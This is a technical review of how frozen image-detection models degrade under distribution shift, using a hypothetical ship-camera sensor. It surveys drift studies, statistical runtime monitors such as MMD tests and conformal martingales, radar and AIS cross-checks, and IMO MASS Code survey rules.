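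The pretrained encoders also had an unfair advantage. Their developers collected the training images recently, so the images probably included many people with 1980s hairstyles, even though the test had a 1970 cutoff. No encoder in a ship detector approved in 2026 can have this advantage, because its training images cannot include the ships of 2031.

The text encoder DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model in the study at predicting star ratings from product reviews, but it lost 6.5 points at sorting scientific papers by subject, while most other models lost about 3. Similarly, a vision encoder that stays accurate over time on portraits may not do so on ships.

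Holzinger and Colletti point out that their networks differ in size as well as design, and that they ran no formal significance tests. Pretrained vision models seem likely to lose somewhat less performance than networks trained from scratch, at least on portraits, but the evidence is too weak to justify testing the pretrained models less often.

### Changes that take no time

Several experiments that people cite as evidence of drift do not measure change over time. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained a detector on daytime pictures from BDD100K, a collection of road scenes, and found that it did much worse at night. This shows that a detector can depend heavily on lighting. However, night recurs daily, and the bearing sensor's ODD already excludes it. The result doesn't show how well the same detector would work by day in five years.

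A difference between places can also be mistaken for a change over time. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of monitoring methods, reports that chest X-ray models are particularly sensitive to differences between hospitals, in how staff take the images, and in how common each disease is. Abrecht and colleagues list the evolution of the world over time and mismatches in the data as separate safety concerns because the two can be confused. If an authority tested a ship detector in Rotterdam in 2026 and in Singapore in 2031, it could not tell whether a drop in recall was due to the passage of five years or the change of port. A comparison over time therefore has to keep the place and the camera the same, or measure their effects separately.

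### Face recognition and masks

Unlike real changes, simulated ones let the experimenter change one thing and leave everything else alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this approach in 2020, when people around the world began to wear face masks.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. NIST keeps an algorithm's parameters fixed during its tests, so these were frozen models. Each algorithm compared a traveller's border-crossing photo with their earlier application photo and decided whether both showed the same person. The researchers then digitally added masks to the border photos and repeated the test. The tests used 6.2 million images of a million people.

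The main metric was the false non-match rate, the share of genuine travellers whom the algorithm fails to recognize, which corresponds to a detector's miss rate. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold to accept no more than one impostor in 100,000. For the best algorithms, the false non-match rate was about 0.3% without masks and about 5% with the masks that covered most of the face. Some other algorithms had rates below 1% without masks but 20% to 50% with them. As with the yearbook models, good results on familiar images did not predict which algorithms would stay accurate after the change.

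Error rates also depended on the type of mask. The median algorithm's false non-match rate was about 10 times as high with a mask that left the nose uncovered as with no mask, and 36 times as high with a mask that reached almost to the eyes. Wide masks caused about twice as many failures as rounder ones. Most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, and the researchers could not explain why. Testing only one kind of mask would therefore have given an auditor a poor estimate of the error rates with other kinds.

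Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help if the failure is systematic. For the same reason, the bearing sensor's fifteen attempts a second may not help.

Each face appears with and without a mask, so the experiment isolates the mask's effect. It does not measure what happened at real borders in 2020. Real masks fit badly and have patterns, and a dark one can make a camera overexpose the skin around the eyes. The algorithms stayed the same during the test, while their inputs changed in a way that was also happening in the real world.

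In November 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. Their median false non-match rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than the older algorithms' median, and some developers had reduced their rates by as much as a factor of ten. The best algorithms still failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, and many that did well without masks failed on 10% to 40% of masked faces. Newer versions were therefore better on average, but a buyer couldn't assume that any particular one would work well on masked faces.

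The follow-up also tested pairs in which both photos showed a mask, which the first test had left out. Most algorithms accepted impostors 10 to 100 times as often on these pairs at the same threshold. When only the border photo showed a mask, the algorithms had usually accepted impostors slightly less often.

### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

The pandemic caused a real change in what hospital X-ray departments saw. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. It used an existing network, fine-tuned on 10,000 further images, to detect 14 findings such as pneumonia.

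In March 2020, cloudy patches in both lungs quickly went from uncommon to common, and patients with other diseases came to hospital less often. Radiologists could easily see both changes. A statistical comparison of the images also detected the drift, with some delay. The model's average score hardly changed during the first wave.

This is good evidence that a large change in the inputs need not do much harm, but weaker evidence that the model remained safe, partly because of the metric. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the scores, but a product in use compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose the bearing sensor's threshold is 0.5 and a dirty lens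 lowers all its scores, for ships and waves alike, by 0.2. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but a ship that used to score 0.6 now scores 0.4, and its box disappears from the screen.

The researchers also averaged scores over all 14 findings. When they changed the share of patients from each hospital site in a separate experiment, the averages moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive. Averaging can therefore hide a problem with one disease, much as overall recall can hide a problem with one type of ship. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the average score could not be used to tell whether the model was useful for recognizing it.

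The labels are another weakness, because software extracted them from the radiologists' written reports. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such automatic labels. If radiologists began to describe lungs differently in 2020, some labels may have been wrong, which would make the stable score harder to interpret.

### A model of ship traffic that hardly aged

The clearest example of a frozen model that kept working comes from shipping, though it uses no camera. *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio transponders that broadcast a ship's identity, position and speed. Some captains switch the transponder off to fish illegally. Far from the coast, only satellites receive the messages, and they miss many of them, so a missing signal doesn't necessarily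 mean that a captain switched the transponder off.

The model takes a ship's last 25 messages and predicts whether a satellite will receive another within ten minutes. If it predicts a message and none arrives, the coastal authority may want to take a closer look. The data were about 4 billion messages that four Norwegian satellites collected in 2020.

The researchers trained one model on January's data and left it unchanged. Its accuracy did not visibly decline over the next eleven months. It was 99.61% in February, reached a low of 99.59% in September, and was 99.90% in December. The researchers also retrained a second model every month on the previous month's data, and reported that the frozen model was never more than 0.15 percentage points behind it. But in their monthly figures, the gap in October was 0.20 points, with the retrained model at 99.84% and the frozen one at 99.64%. In November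 the frozen model was ahead by 0.08 points.

In October, the frozen model was wrong on 0.36% of cases and the retrained one on 0.16%. This gap of 0.20 points may be negligible for this purpose, but because both error rates are so low, it means the frozen model made more than twice as many errors. On average over the eleven months, the frozen model made about a third more errors than the retrained one.

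Bernabé and colleagues attribute the stability to how they encode a ship's movements. The history given to the model consists of the time and distance between successive messages, the ship's speed, and the time of day, without dates or coordinates. Only the most recent position is given as latitude and longitude. A trawler that moves slowly back and forth therefore produces much the same history off Norway in January as off Chile in August.

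Relative movement is also more constrained than appearance. A loaded tanker can't stop or turn abruptly. Under the AIS standard, transponders report every 2 to 10 seconds under way and every 3 minutes at anchor, and the satellites follow regular orbits. Adding sails to a tanker changes its image, but its AIS messages will look much the same.

The test was easier than real use in some ways. In each month's data, exactly half of the cases had a further message within ten minutes, which rules out label shift, although the number of messages varied from 80 million in December to 513 million in May. The test also covered a single year with the same group of satellites. An additional satellite could receive messages from places where silence used to be normal, which would change the right answer for the same history. Relative encoding does not protect against this kind of concept shift.

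A camera system could also use relative movement, for instance by tracking how a ship's bearing changes between images. But it would first have to detect the ship, which still depends on what the ship looks like.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

The results are easier to compare as error rates than as points of accuracy lost. The table leaves out the X-ray study because AUROC cannot be converted into an error rate.

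| Study and model | Change | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngan and colleagues, best algorithms | Digital masks | 0.3% | about 5% |
| Yao and colleagues, portraits | Years after 1970 | 2.0% | 20.5% |
| Holzinger and Colletti, convolutional network | Later years, many cutoffs | 7.2% | about 21% |
| Yao and colleagues, satellite images | 2016–2017 | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| Bernabé and colleagues, ship traffic | March–December 2020 | 0.39% (February) | 0.10–0.41% |

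The increase ranges from none to about seventeenfold, and it depends little on how much time passed and more on what changed and whether the model relied on it. Masks became common within weeks, and their simulated effect was larger in relative terms than the effect of four decades of changing fashion on the portraits.

Sudden change shows up clearly in the results, but tests at fixed dates can easily miss it. An airport that tested its face recognition in February 2020 would still have had a good result on file in April, when the system was failing. The X-ray study shows that a sudden change can also leave the average score almost unchanged.

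Gradual change has the opposite problem, because each year's loss may be too small to measure. Suppose the bearing sensor's recall starts at 99.6% and falls by 0.2 percentage points a year. In a test with 984 ships, the expected number of misses rises from about 4 to about 6 in the first year, which could easily be chance. After five years it is about 14, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Comparing results with the original audit would then show the decline more clearly than comparing them with the previous year's. The results for portraits and satellite images suggest that real declines are less steady, with some later years better than earlier ones.

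When the change is seasonal, the performance loss disappears without any repair to the model. The gap between the frozen and retrained traffic models was widest from June to October and was gone by December. An authority that tested the frozen model only in December would have missed the gap. Bernabé and colleagues attribute it to the seasons and recommend training on data from several seasons. Their explanation is plausible, but one year of data can't establish a seasonal pattern because it doesn't show whether the gap would have returned the following summer.

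### How little this says about ship cameras

None of these studies followed a ship's camera from one year to the next. The traffic model is the only one from the sea, and it does not use images. The driving experiment used an object detector but compared day with night. The studies that cover many years of images use yearbook photos and satellite images, and their models only assign a label to each whole image.

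A ship detector has a harder task because it must also find the ship, which may be a few pixels wide against waves or a harbour wall, using a camera that ages in salt air. These factors could make its losses larger than those in the table. But merchant ships stay in service for decades, so the fleet changes much more slowly than teenagers' hairstyles. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, so the results for portraits and land use are not a sound basis for estimating the bearing sensor's annual rate of decline.

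The missing measurement would not be technically difficult. A ferry company could keep one camera on one route, save a random sample of images every month, have people label them by the same rules each year, and run the same frozen detector on all of them. The first year would give some idea of how the detector's accuracy varies with the seasons, and later years would begin to separate that variation from a lasting decline. The company would have to record when the crew cleaned or replaced the camera, because otherwise it could mistake the effect of a dirty lens for a change in the ships.

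## Detecting harmful change while the model is in use

The ferry company would find out how its detector's performance was changing only after people had labelled months of images. A ship in service produces images all day, but nobody marks the correct boxes on them. A monitor is a program that runs alongside the frozen model and raises an alarm when something important seems to have changed. It can use only the images, the model's outputs, the ship's other sensors, and perhaps a few labels that arrive later.

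Not every change deserves an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the model's expected error by more than a tolerance ε that the user chose in advance:

Rₜ(h) > R₀(h) + ε.

For the bearing sensor, R₀ could be the 0.4% miss rate from the fictitious audit. An ε of 4.6 percentage points would then put the limit at the 5% miss rate that the success criterion allows. A smaller ε would give earlier warning.

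People cannot reliably judge how much a change will harm a model by how large the change looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were motion-blurred, crossed by a zigzag line, or slightly shifted. The shifted digits looked the least damaged, but they were the only ones that consistently harmed the network's performance.

The tolerance should depend on the consequences of an error, but *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats a drop in accuracy as benign if sampling noise could explain it. With 1,280 test cases, that covers any drop of up to about 4.8 percentage points. Under this rule, a fall in a ship detector's recall from 99.6% to 94.8% would count as benign, even though the detector would no longer meet its 95% criterion.

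### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares sensor readings with the ODD. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the current conditions measured by the vehicle's sensors satisfy the ODD specification. For the bearing sensor, the inputs would be roll, pitch, light and visibility. The monitor compares each reading with its limit and outputs "inside" or "outside". If the ship rolls by 6°, ship recognition switches off and the screen can show the officer why.

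Fog is harder to measure than roll. The data sheet requires "clear visibility" without giving a distance, so someone has to choose an instrument and a limit. *Formalization of Operational Domain* notes that techniques for measuring operating conditions remain largely unstandardized. Two ships with the same certificate could therefore switch off their models in different densities of fog.

Even perfect measurements would cover only the listed conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, points out that developers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain. The limits engineers set for a whole system may also differ from those of the model's training data.

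Some maritime engineers want to fill this gap with estimates of the model's own uncertainty. In the abstract of a talk, Jungbauer of TKMS ATLAS ELEKTRONIK proposes separating uncertainty caused by noise in the sensor data from uncertainty caused by situations the model has not learned about. If uncertainty about a detected object rises, the ship's path planner would keep a larger distance from it or put the ship into a "minimum risk condition". Jungbauer claims that such measures can robustly detect situations missing from the training data, but the abstract gives no results. The response also depends on a detected object, so a ship that the detector misses completely would not trigger it.

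Other maritime monitors address different faults. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) looks for unusual patterns in a vessel's controls and motions, which might reveal a steering problem but not a camera problem. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), a talk for Thales UK, lists health monitoring and watchdogs among its safety mechanisms. A watchdog detects that a program has stopped responding, so it would miss a detector that has drifted but still delivers its output on time.

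An alarm that hands control to a person must also come early enough for that person to respond. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of using vision-language models to recognize hazards at sea, cites survey results suggesting that a merchant ship's crew may need minutes to respond and regain an overview. Two ships that are two nautical miles apart and heading straight toward each other, each at 15 knots, meet in four minutes.

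### Comparing new images with old ones

A two-sample test compares a set of images from the time of the audit with a recent set to assess whether both could have come from the same population. It needs no labels. Images contain too many pixels for a direct comparison to work well, so a network usually first reduces each image to a few hundred numbers, called features, that summarize its content.

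One common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed into a test. It requires a kernel k(a, b), a measure of how similar two lists of features are. A usual choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that σ determines. If x and x′ are two random old images and z and z′ two random new ones, then

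MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)].

This is the average similarity among the old images, plus the average similarity among the new ones, minus twice the average similarity between old and new images. With this kernel, it is zero only if the features have the same distribution in both populations.

Suppose the new container terminal raises the share of images showing ships in front of cranes from 10% to 50%, and the features only distinguish these images from those of ships against open water. Two images of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and two of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1. The average similarity is then 0.838 between two old images, 0.55 between two new ones, and 0.55 between an old and a new one, so MMD² is 0.838 + 0.55 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.288.

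Even two samples from the same population give an MMD² slightly different from zero. The program therefore mixes the old and new images, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates MMD², repeating this process perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the one between the old and new images, the program reports a change.

The formula for MMD² does not involve the detector, so the result is 0.288 whether the detector misses 5% of ships in front of cranes, half of them, or none. Similarly, the statistical comparison of chest X-rays by Kore and colleagues detected the pandemic while the model's average score hardly changed.

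Random splitting also assumes that the images are independent. One hour of video contains 54,000 images but perhaps only three ships. A program that treated these as 54,000 independent observations would report a change almost every hour, because the next three ships will look different. Taking one image from each encounter would reduce this problem, but the monitor would need weeks to collect enough images.

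Engineers can apply the same test to the model's outputs, such as its scores. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes tests of this kind, which work because label shift changes how often a classifier predicts each class. An advantage of testing outputs is that a slight green tint causes no alarm if it doesn't change them. However, the test would raise an alarm as soon as a ship sailed from a crowded strait into the open ocean, although recall is the same in both places.

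### Scoring single images

An out-of-distribution score rates each image separately by how much it differs from the training images, so it doesn't need a batch of images as two-sample tests do. One way to calculate the score is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder usually reconstructs an image well if it resembles the training images and badly if it doesn't. The score is the difference between the image and its reconstruction, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed limit.

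Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, tested this for the US Navy, which wants to use cameras for automatic tracking on aircraft carrier decks. Their experiments used small images of digits, rotated by different angles. An autoencoder trained on digits rotated by up to 10° made larger errors the further new digits were from that range. A classifier trained on the same range correctly classified 100% of digits rotated by 10–20°, but only 22% of those rotated by 90–120°.

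Both groups of digits were outside the training range. A monitor that raised an alarm at the edge of that range would have stopped a classifier that was making no mistakes. Setting the limit sensibly requires labelled images of the unfamiliar kind, to measure how accuracy falls as the score rises.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), recommends judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar images, because models also make errors on familiar ones. This seems right for ships too, since an officer needs to know whether a vessel is missing from the screen.

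Distance makes these scores less informative at sea. At two nautical miles, the six rotors of the *Spirit of Toulouse* cover about 42 of the camera's 5 million pixels, so a score for the whole image would depend almost entirely on the water and sky. Scoring just the area inside each bounding box would solve this only for ships the model has detected.

### Confidence scores and the blur experiment

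The detector already gives every box a confidence score, so monitoring the average score takes almost no extra computation. The average can also estimate accuracy without labels. If a detector's scores are calibrated, 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct, so the average score of all boxes equals the share that are correct.

That share is precision, however, which does not measure how many ships have no box. The scores may also become miscalibrated when the images change. Ferreira and colleagues point out that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so raw scores alone are not enough to detect failures.

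*Effects of Model Drift on Ship Detection Models*, by Agarwal, Vo and colleagues at University College Dublin and Dell Technologies, describes a 2024 experiment on how worsening images can affect the scores. The researchers trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, for 300 passes through clear images from LEVIR-Ship, a collection of 3,896 medium-resolution satellite images. They then tested it on clear images and on images with four strengths of artificial blur. The blur replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, from a square of 5 by 5 pixels at the mildest level to 11 by 11 at the strongest.

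Their main metric was average precision at a required IoU of 0.5. This is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the score threshold varies. A perfect detector has an average precision of 1. They measured confidence scores and the number of detections using only boxes that scored at least 0.25.

| Blur | Average precision | Mean confidence | Median confidence | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
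| None | 0.777 | 0.606 | 0.659 | 603 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.561 | 0.606 | 0.662 | 485 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.417 | 0.579 | 0.620 | 388 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.304 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 311 |
| 11 × 11 | 0.197 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 222 |

At the strongest blur, average precision had fallen by 75% and the number of detections by 63%, but mean confidence by only 21%. The mildest blur is more worrying for relying on confidence, because average precision had already fallen by 28% while mean confidence was still 0.606 and median confidence had risen slightly.

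The threshold of 0.25 probably explains much of this. Suppose a detector gives three ships scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, for an average of 0.57. If blur lowers each score by 0.1, the third falls below the threshold and the detector drops that ship. Mean confidence then rises to 0.6, the average of the two remaining scores, even though both of them fell.

The number of detections fell at every level of blur, including the mildest, so it looks like the better signal. But blurring an image doesn't change how many ships it contains, whereas at sea the number of ships in view varies. A ship's camera that produced 603 detections in one week and 485 in the next might have a dirty lens, or might have met less traffic. The experiment also tested only artificial blur on images taken from above. Agarwal and colleagues call their work preliminary and leave the development of a drift detector to future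 research.

*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) tested similar signals against a more elaborate one on road images. It used each signal to predict, for each image, whether a frozen detector of cars and people had performed below a critical level, and used AUROC to measure how well the signal separated failed images from successful ones.

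On scenes from the same collection as the training images, the detector's mean confidence predicted failures with an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. A second network, trained to predict failures from the detector's internal features, reached 0.80 to 0.90. On scenes from a different collection, the second network ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, so it also became less reliable on some unfamiliar scenes. It flagged only 52% to 66% of failed images from the familiar collection and about 80% from the unfamiliar one.

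The researchers expected crowded scenes to cause failures, but using the number of boxes to predict failure gave an AUROC between 0.11 and 0.37 on familiar scenes. The failures apparently tended to be images with few boxes, which fits the blur experiment. On unfamiliar scenes, the AUROC was 0.38 to 0.50, much closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A rule that flags images with few boxes may therefore work in one place and be almost useless in another.

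### Testing every day without constant false alarms

All these statistics vary by chance, and a monitor checks them repeatedly. If nothing has changed, a daily test at the 5% level will still raise about 365 × 0.05 = 18 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, there is a 51% chance of at least one in the first two weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the related mistake of repeatedly checking a growing sample with a test meant to be used once. The test's error rate soon exceeded its intended limit of 10%.

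Dividing a 5% false-alarm probability equally among 365 daily tests would set each test's significance level at 0.014%, so the tests would miss all but the most extreme changes. Sequential tests avoid this problem by accumulating evidence from day to day. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains one type as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

The bets are on conformal p-values. Suppose the monitor has 999 reference images and takes one new image a day. It scores all 1,000 images for strangeness, for example by an autoencoder's error. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 scores that are at least as high as the new image's score, with ties broken at random. If the new image ranks about 50th, its p-value is about 0.05. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

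An imaginary bettor starts with M₀ = 1 and bets each day that the p-value will be small. One of the betting rules that Prinster and colleagues use gives

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1.5 − pₜ).

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the bettor's money by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average factor is exactly 1, so the game is fair. Mathematicians call the bettor's money in a fair game a martingale. The monitor raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%. A run of daily p-values of 0.05 would trigger it on the ninth day.

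The false-alarm guarantee comes from Ville's inequality:

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α, if nothing has changed.

A bettor who starts a fair game with 1 can't end with more than 1 on average. If the bettor has probability q of ever reaching 20 and always stops there, the average is at least 20q, so q can be at most 1/20. The chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, whereas the daily test raises about 18 a year.

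The drawback is that a long quiet period delays later alarms. Someone who bet in this way every day for a quiet year would typically have less than a ten-millionth of the original money left. Reaching the alarm level would then take about 53 days in a row with p-values of 0.05, instead of nine. Prinster and colleagues reduce such losses by spreading the money over bets on small p-values, bets on large ones, and no bet at all. Another remedy is to start a fresh test at every step, but this weakens the guarantee. According to Podkopaev and Ramdas, the average time to a false alarm is then guaranteed only to be at least 1/α steps, which is 20 days for daily tests with an α of 5%.

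The guarantee also applies only if nothing has changed, but conditions at sea always change. If the reference images are from summer, winter light can trigger a correct but useless alarm. Prinster and colleagues therefore give more weight to reference examples that resemble the current inputs when they calculate the p-values. In their example, a model predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. A moderate increase in young adults, whom the training data cover well, should not cause an alarm, but a much older group of patients should, because too few reference examples resemble them. This version scores each prediction against the true outcome, so it requires labels.

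### When the images stay the same

Another example is a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children. The risk at each age changes, while the mix of patients' ages stays the same. A martingale that uses only the inputs raises no alarm, but one that uses the true outcomes does. This difference indicates that concept shift is the cause.

Without labels, no monitor can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as a new minimum size for a "ship". The frozen model's outputs also stay the same, and so do MMD, an autoencoder's error and mean confidence, because they are all calculated from images or outputs. Someone has to label images under the new definition, or at least tell the people responsible for the monitor that the definition has changed.

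### Estimating harm with few labels or none

When the images do change, one way to estimate the resulting harm is to reproduce the change on older data whose right answers are known, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. An operator of the bearing sensor could measure how blurred the recent images are, blur the labelled audit images by the same amount, run the detector on them and count the misses.

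Leest and colleagues also separate changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, because either can cause the same shift and the remedies differ. On a ship, low contrast might come from haze along a new route or salt on the lens, and cleaning the lens only helps with the salt. In their experiments on real data sets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved the estimates. But the method can't easily reproduce the arrival of a ship type that has no labelled images.

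Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They use labelled data to choose a threshold so that most cases with a predicted error above it have a large actual error. They then track the share of new cases above the threshold, and a sequential test raises an alarm when this share has clearly risen by more than a set tolerance.

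The second model, which predicts the first model's errors, doesn't have to be very accurate. In one experiment, a network that classified photos of faces did badly on men with blond hair. The second model explained only about a third of the variation in the network's errors, but the monitor still detected the problem when the researchers increased the share of these photos.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained income-prediction models on 2014 census data from individual US states and tested them on data from other states and years. The monitor detected less than half of the harmful shifts (48%), but only about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

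The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it assumes that cases the second model wrongly marks as high-error do not become more common than they were in the labelled data. There is no guarantee that the monitor will detect harm, which matters for new ship types. The second model could learn that blond men were difficult because the labelled data already contained them. If ships with wing sails are missing from the labelled data, the second model has no examples from which to learn that the detector misses them.

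*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to detect failures. If several models do equally well on old data but give different answers on new data, some of them must be wrong. The method provably resists false alarms from harmless shifts. However, ship detectors trained on similar images could all miss the same vessel, leaving no disagreement to detect.

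Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that the assumptions behind purely label-free methods are hard to validate. They add a small number of true labels. A second model labels a large set of images automatically, people label a small random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the estimate. In its simplest form,

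estimated error = error by automatic labels on the large set + (error by true labels − error by automatic labels) on the small set.

Suppose the ship detector has an error rate of 2% on 10,000 images, according to automatic labels. On another 200 images, its error rate is 1.5% according to automatic labels and 3.5% according to human labels. The corrected estimate is 2% + (3.5% − 1.5%) = 4%.

Their limit on false alarms holds even if the automatic labels are poor, though the estimate becomes less precise. It requires new true labels in every round. Their experiments covered image classification, language models and telecommunications, not ship detection. Still, this looks like the most promising approach for an authority, since random images with human labels can reveal both missed ships and a changed definition. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*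 (2026) notes that several recent detectors of harmful shift have no procedure for responding to an alarm, so somebody still has to decide when an alarm should lead to a re-audit.

### Finding missed ships with radar and AIS

A detector draws no box around a ship it misses and therefore gives it no confidence score. The detector's output can't reveal the miss, but other evidence sometimes can. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes several such checks for robots and cars. One compares the images from a pair of cameras and tracks each object over time. If the detector finds an object in only one camera's image, or if an object suddenly disappears from a sequence, the detector may have missed it. Another uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to label the road automatically and measure how well a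 camera model recognizes it.

Following objects over time would help with a ship whose box flickers, but not with one the detector never finds, because there is no earlier box to follow. A second camera that feeds the same model may have the same problem. Radar and AIS are more useful because they don't depend on what the ship looks like.

The program takes each AIS or radar target that should be within the camera's field of view and range, calculates its bearing, and looks for a box in that direction. The share of targets with a matching box is an estimate of recall. When a box is missing, the program saves the image for a person to look at later.

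The person is necessary because many mismatches have causes other than detector error. The other ship may be behind a headland or hidden by a larger vessel, and a radar echo may come from a buoy or a wave. AIS positions can also be several seconds old. A ship at 20 knots moves about 100 metres in ten seconds, which shifts its bearing by roughly 11° if it crosses 500 metres ahead. The program will report misses that did not happen if it accepts only boxes very close to the expected bearing, but too wide a tolerance may let it match a missed ship with its neighbour's box.

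AIS also covers only part of the traffic. International rules require it on passenger ships and larger cargo ships, but many yachts and small fishing boats don't carry it, and some captains switch it off. Suppose a camera passes 2,000 vessels with AIS in a month and the detector finds 1,980 of them. The camera also passes 500 small craft without AIS, and the detector finds 400. The AIS check gives a recall of 99.0%, while true recall is 95.2%. If the detector later finds only 250 of the small craft, true recall falls to 89.2%, but the AIS check still gives 99.0%.

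Radar can detect boats without AIS, but small wooden or plastic boats reflect it weakly, and their echoes can be lost among those from waves. Suppose a area has equal numbers of large ships and small boats. Radar finds 99% of the large ships and 40% of the small boats, while the camera finds 99% and 50%. Even if the two sensors' misses are unrelated within each group, the camera will detect about 85% of the vessels that radar finds, although its true recall is 74.5%. The check overstates the camera's recall because radar also tends to miss the boats that are hardest for the camera.

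An operator can reduce this bias by reporting large and small vessels separately, but a boat that appears in neither radar nor AIS data will be missing from both groups. To find out how many of those boats the camera misses, someone has to look for boats in a random sample of images.

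## What current rules require when the environment changes

A shipowner whose detector seems to work has little reason to pay for a search of random images for missed boats unless a rule requires it. A frozen model can get worse when its environment changes, but many approval rules assume that products get worse only because they wear out or someone alters them.

Suppose an authority approves the bearing sensor in 2026. By 2031 its weights, threshold and camera have not changed, and the ship still sails the same route. But 5% of the ships encountered on that route now have wing sails, and the detector misses 30% of those. Must anyone reassess the sensor, and if so, who and when? The question is easier if the owner has moved the ship to another ocean.

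What companies must do when the environment changes depends partly on the legal force of each text. An EU regulation binds companies directly. The MASS Code is voluntary, so each government decides whether ships under its flag have to follow it. Classification societies are private organizations that inspect ships and often issue certificates for governments. They publish both rules for the ships they certify and guidance, which is not binding. Drafts and requests for comments are not binding either.

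### Which ships the MASS Code covers

IMO's MASS Code covers only cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. It excludes passenger ferries, even those with the same sensor, as well as warships and high-speed cargo craft. The Code also applies only if the flag state's government "deems that compliance with other applicable instruments is impracticable or insufficient".

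According to the preamble, a ship's status as a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) depends on whether autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do. More automation does not by itself make an ordinary ship a MASS. The bearing sensor shows directions to an officer who still keeps a lookout, so a government could reasonably treat it as an aid and leave the ship outside the Code. If the same data stream feeds a system that steers around other ships, the case for applying the Code is much stronger. Two identical frozen detectors can therefore come under different rules, depending on how each ship uses the output.

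### Surveys and certificates

If the Code does apply, the ship needs a MASS Safety Certificate, which the government or an organization it recognizes issues after an initial survey. That survey should include complete inspection and testing of the autonomous functions. Annual and intermediate surveys follow, with general inspection and testing "as appropriate", including a review of operational records. A renewal survey should include tests and confirm that the ship is "fit for the service for which the MASS is intended". IMO ties the dates to those of the ship's SOLAS certificates, which last at most five years for cargo ships.

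These surveys are due whether or not anything has changed, so they would cover the detector in the 2031 case. They might still miss the problem, because the Code doesn't require new test images. A surveyor could run the 2026 images through the detector again, and because the detector is frozen, it would find the same 980 of 984 ships. The rerun could reveal a damaged computer or an unauthorized software change, but not drift.

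The Code also provides for additional surveys after major repairs, renewals or modifications. IMO gives four examples:

- software replacements or updates that may affect compatibility, security or stability;
- modifications to the Concept of Operations (ConOps), the document that describes the ship and its intended use;
- repairs after serious failures or defects;
- changes to the list of remote operations centres from which people on shore can control the ship.

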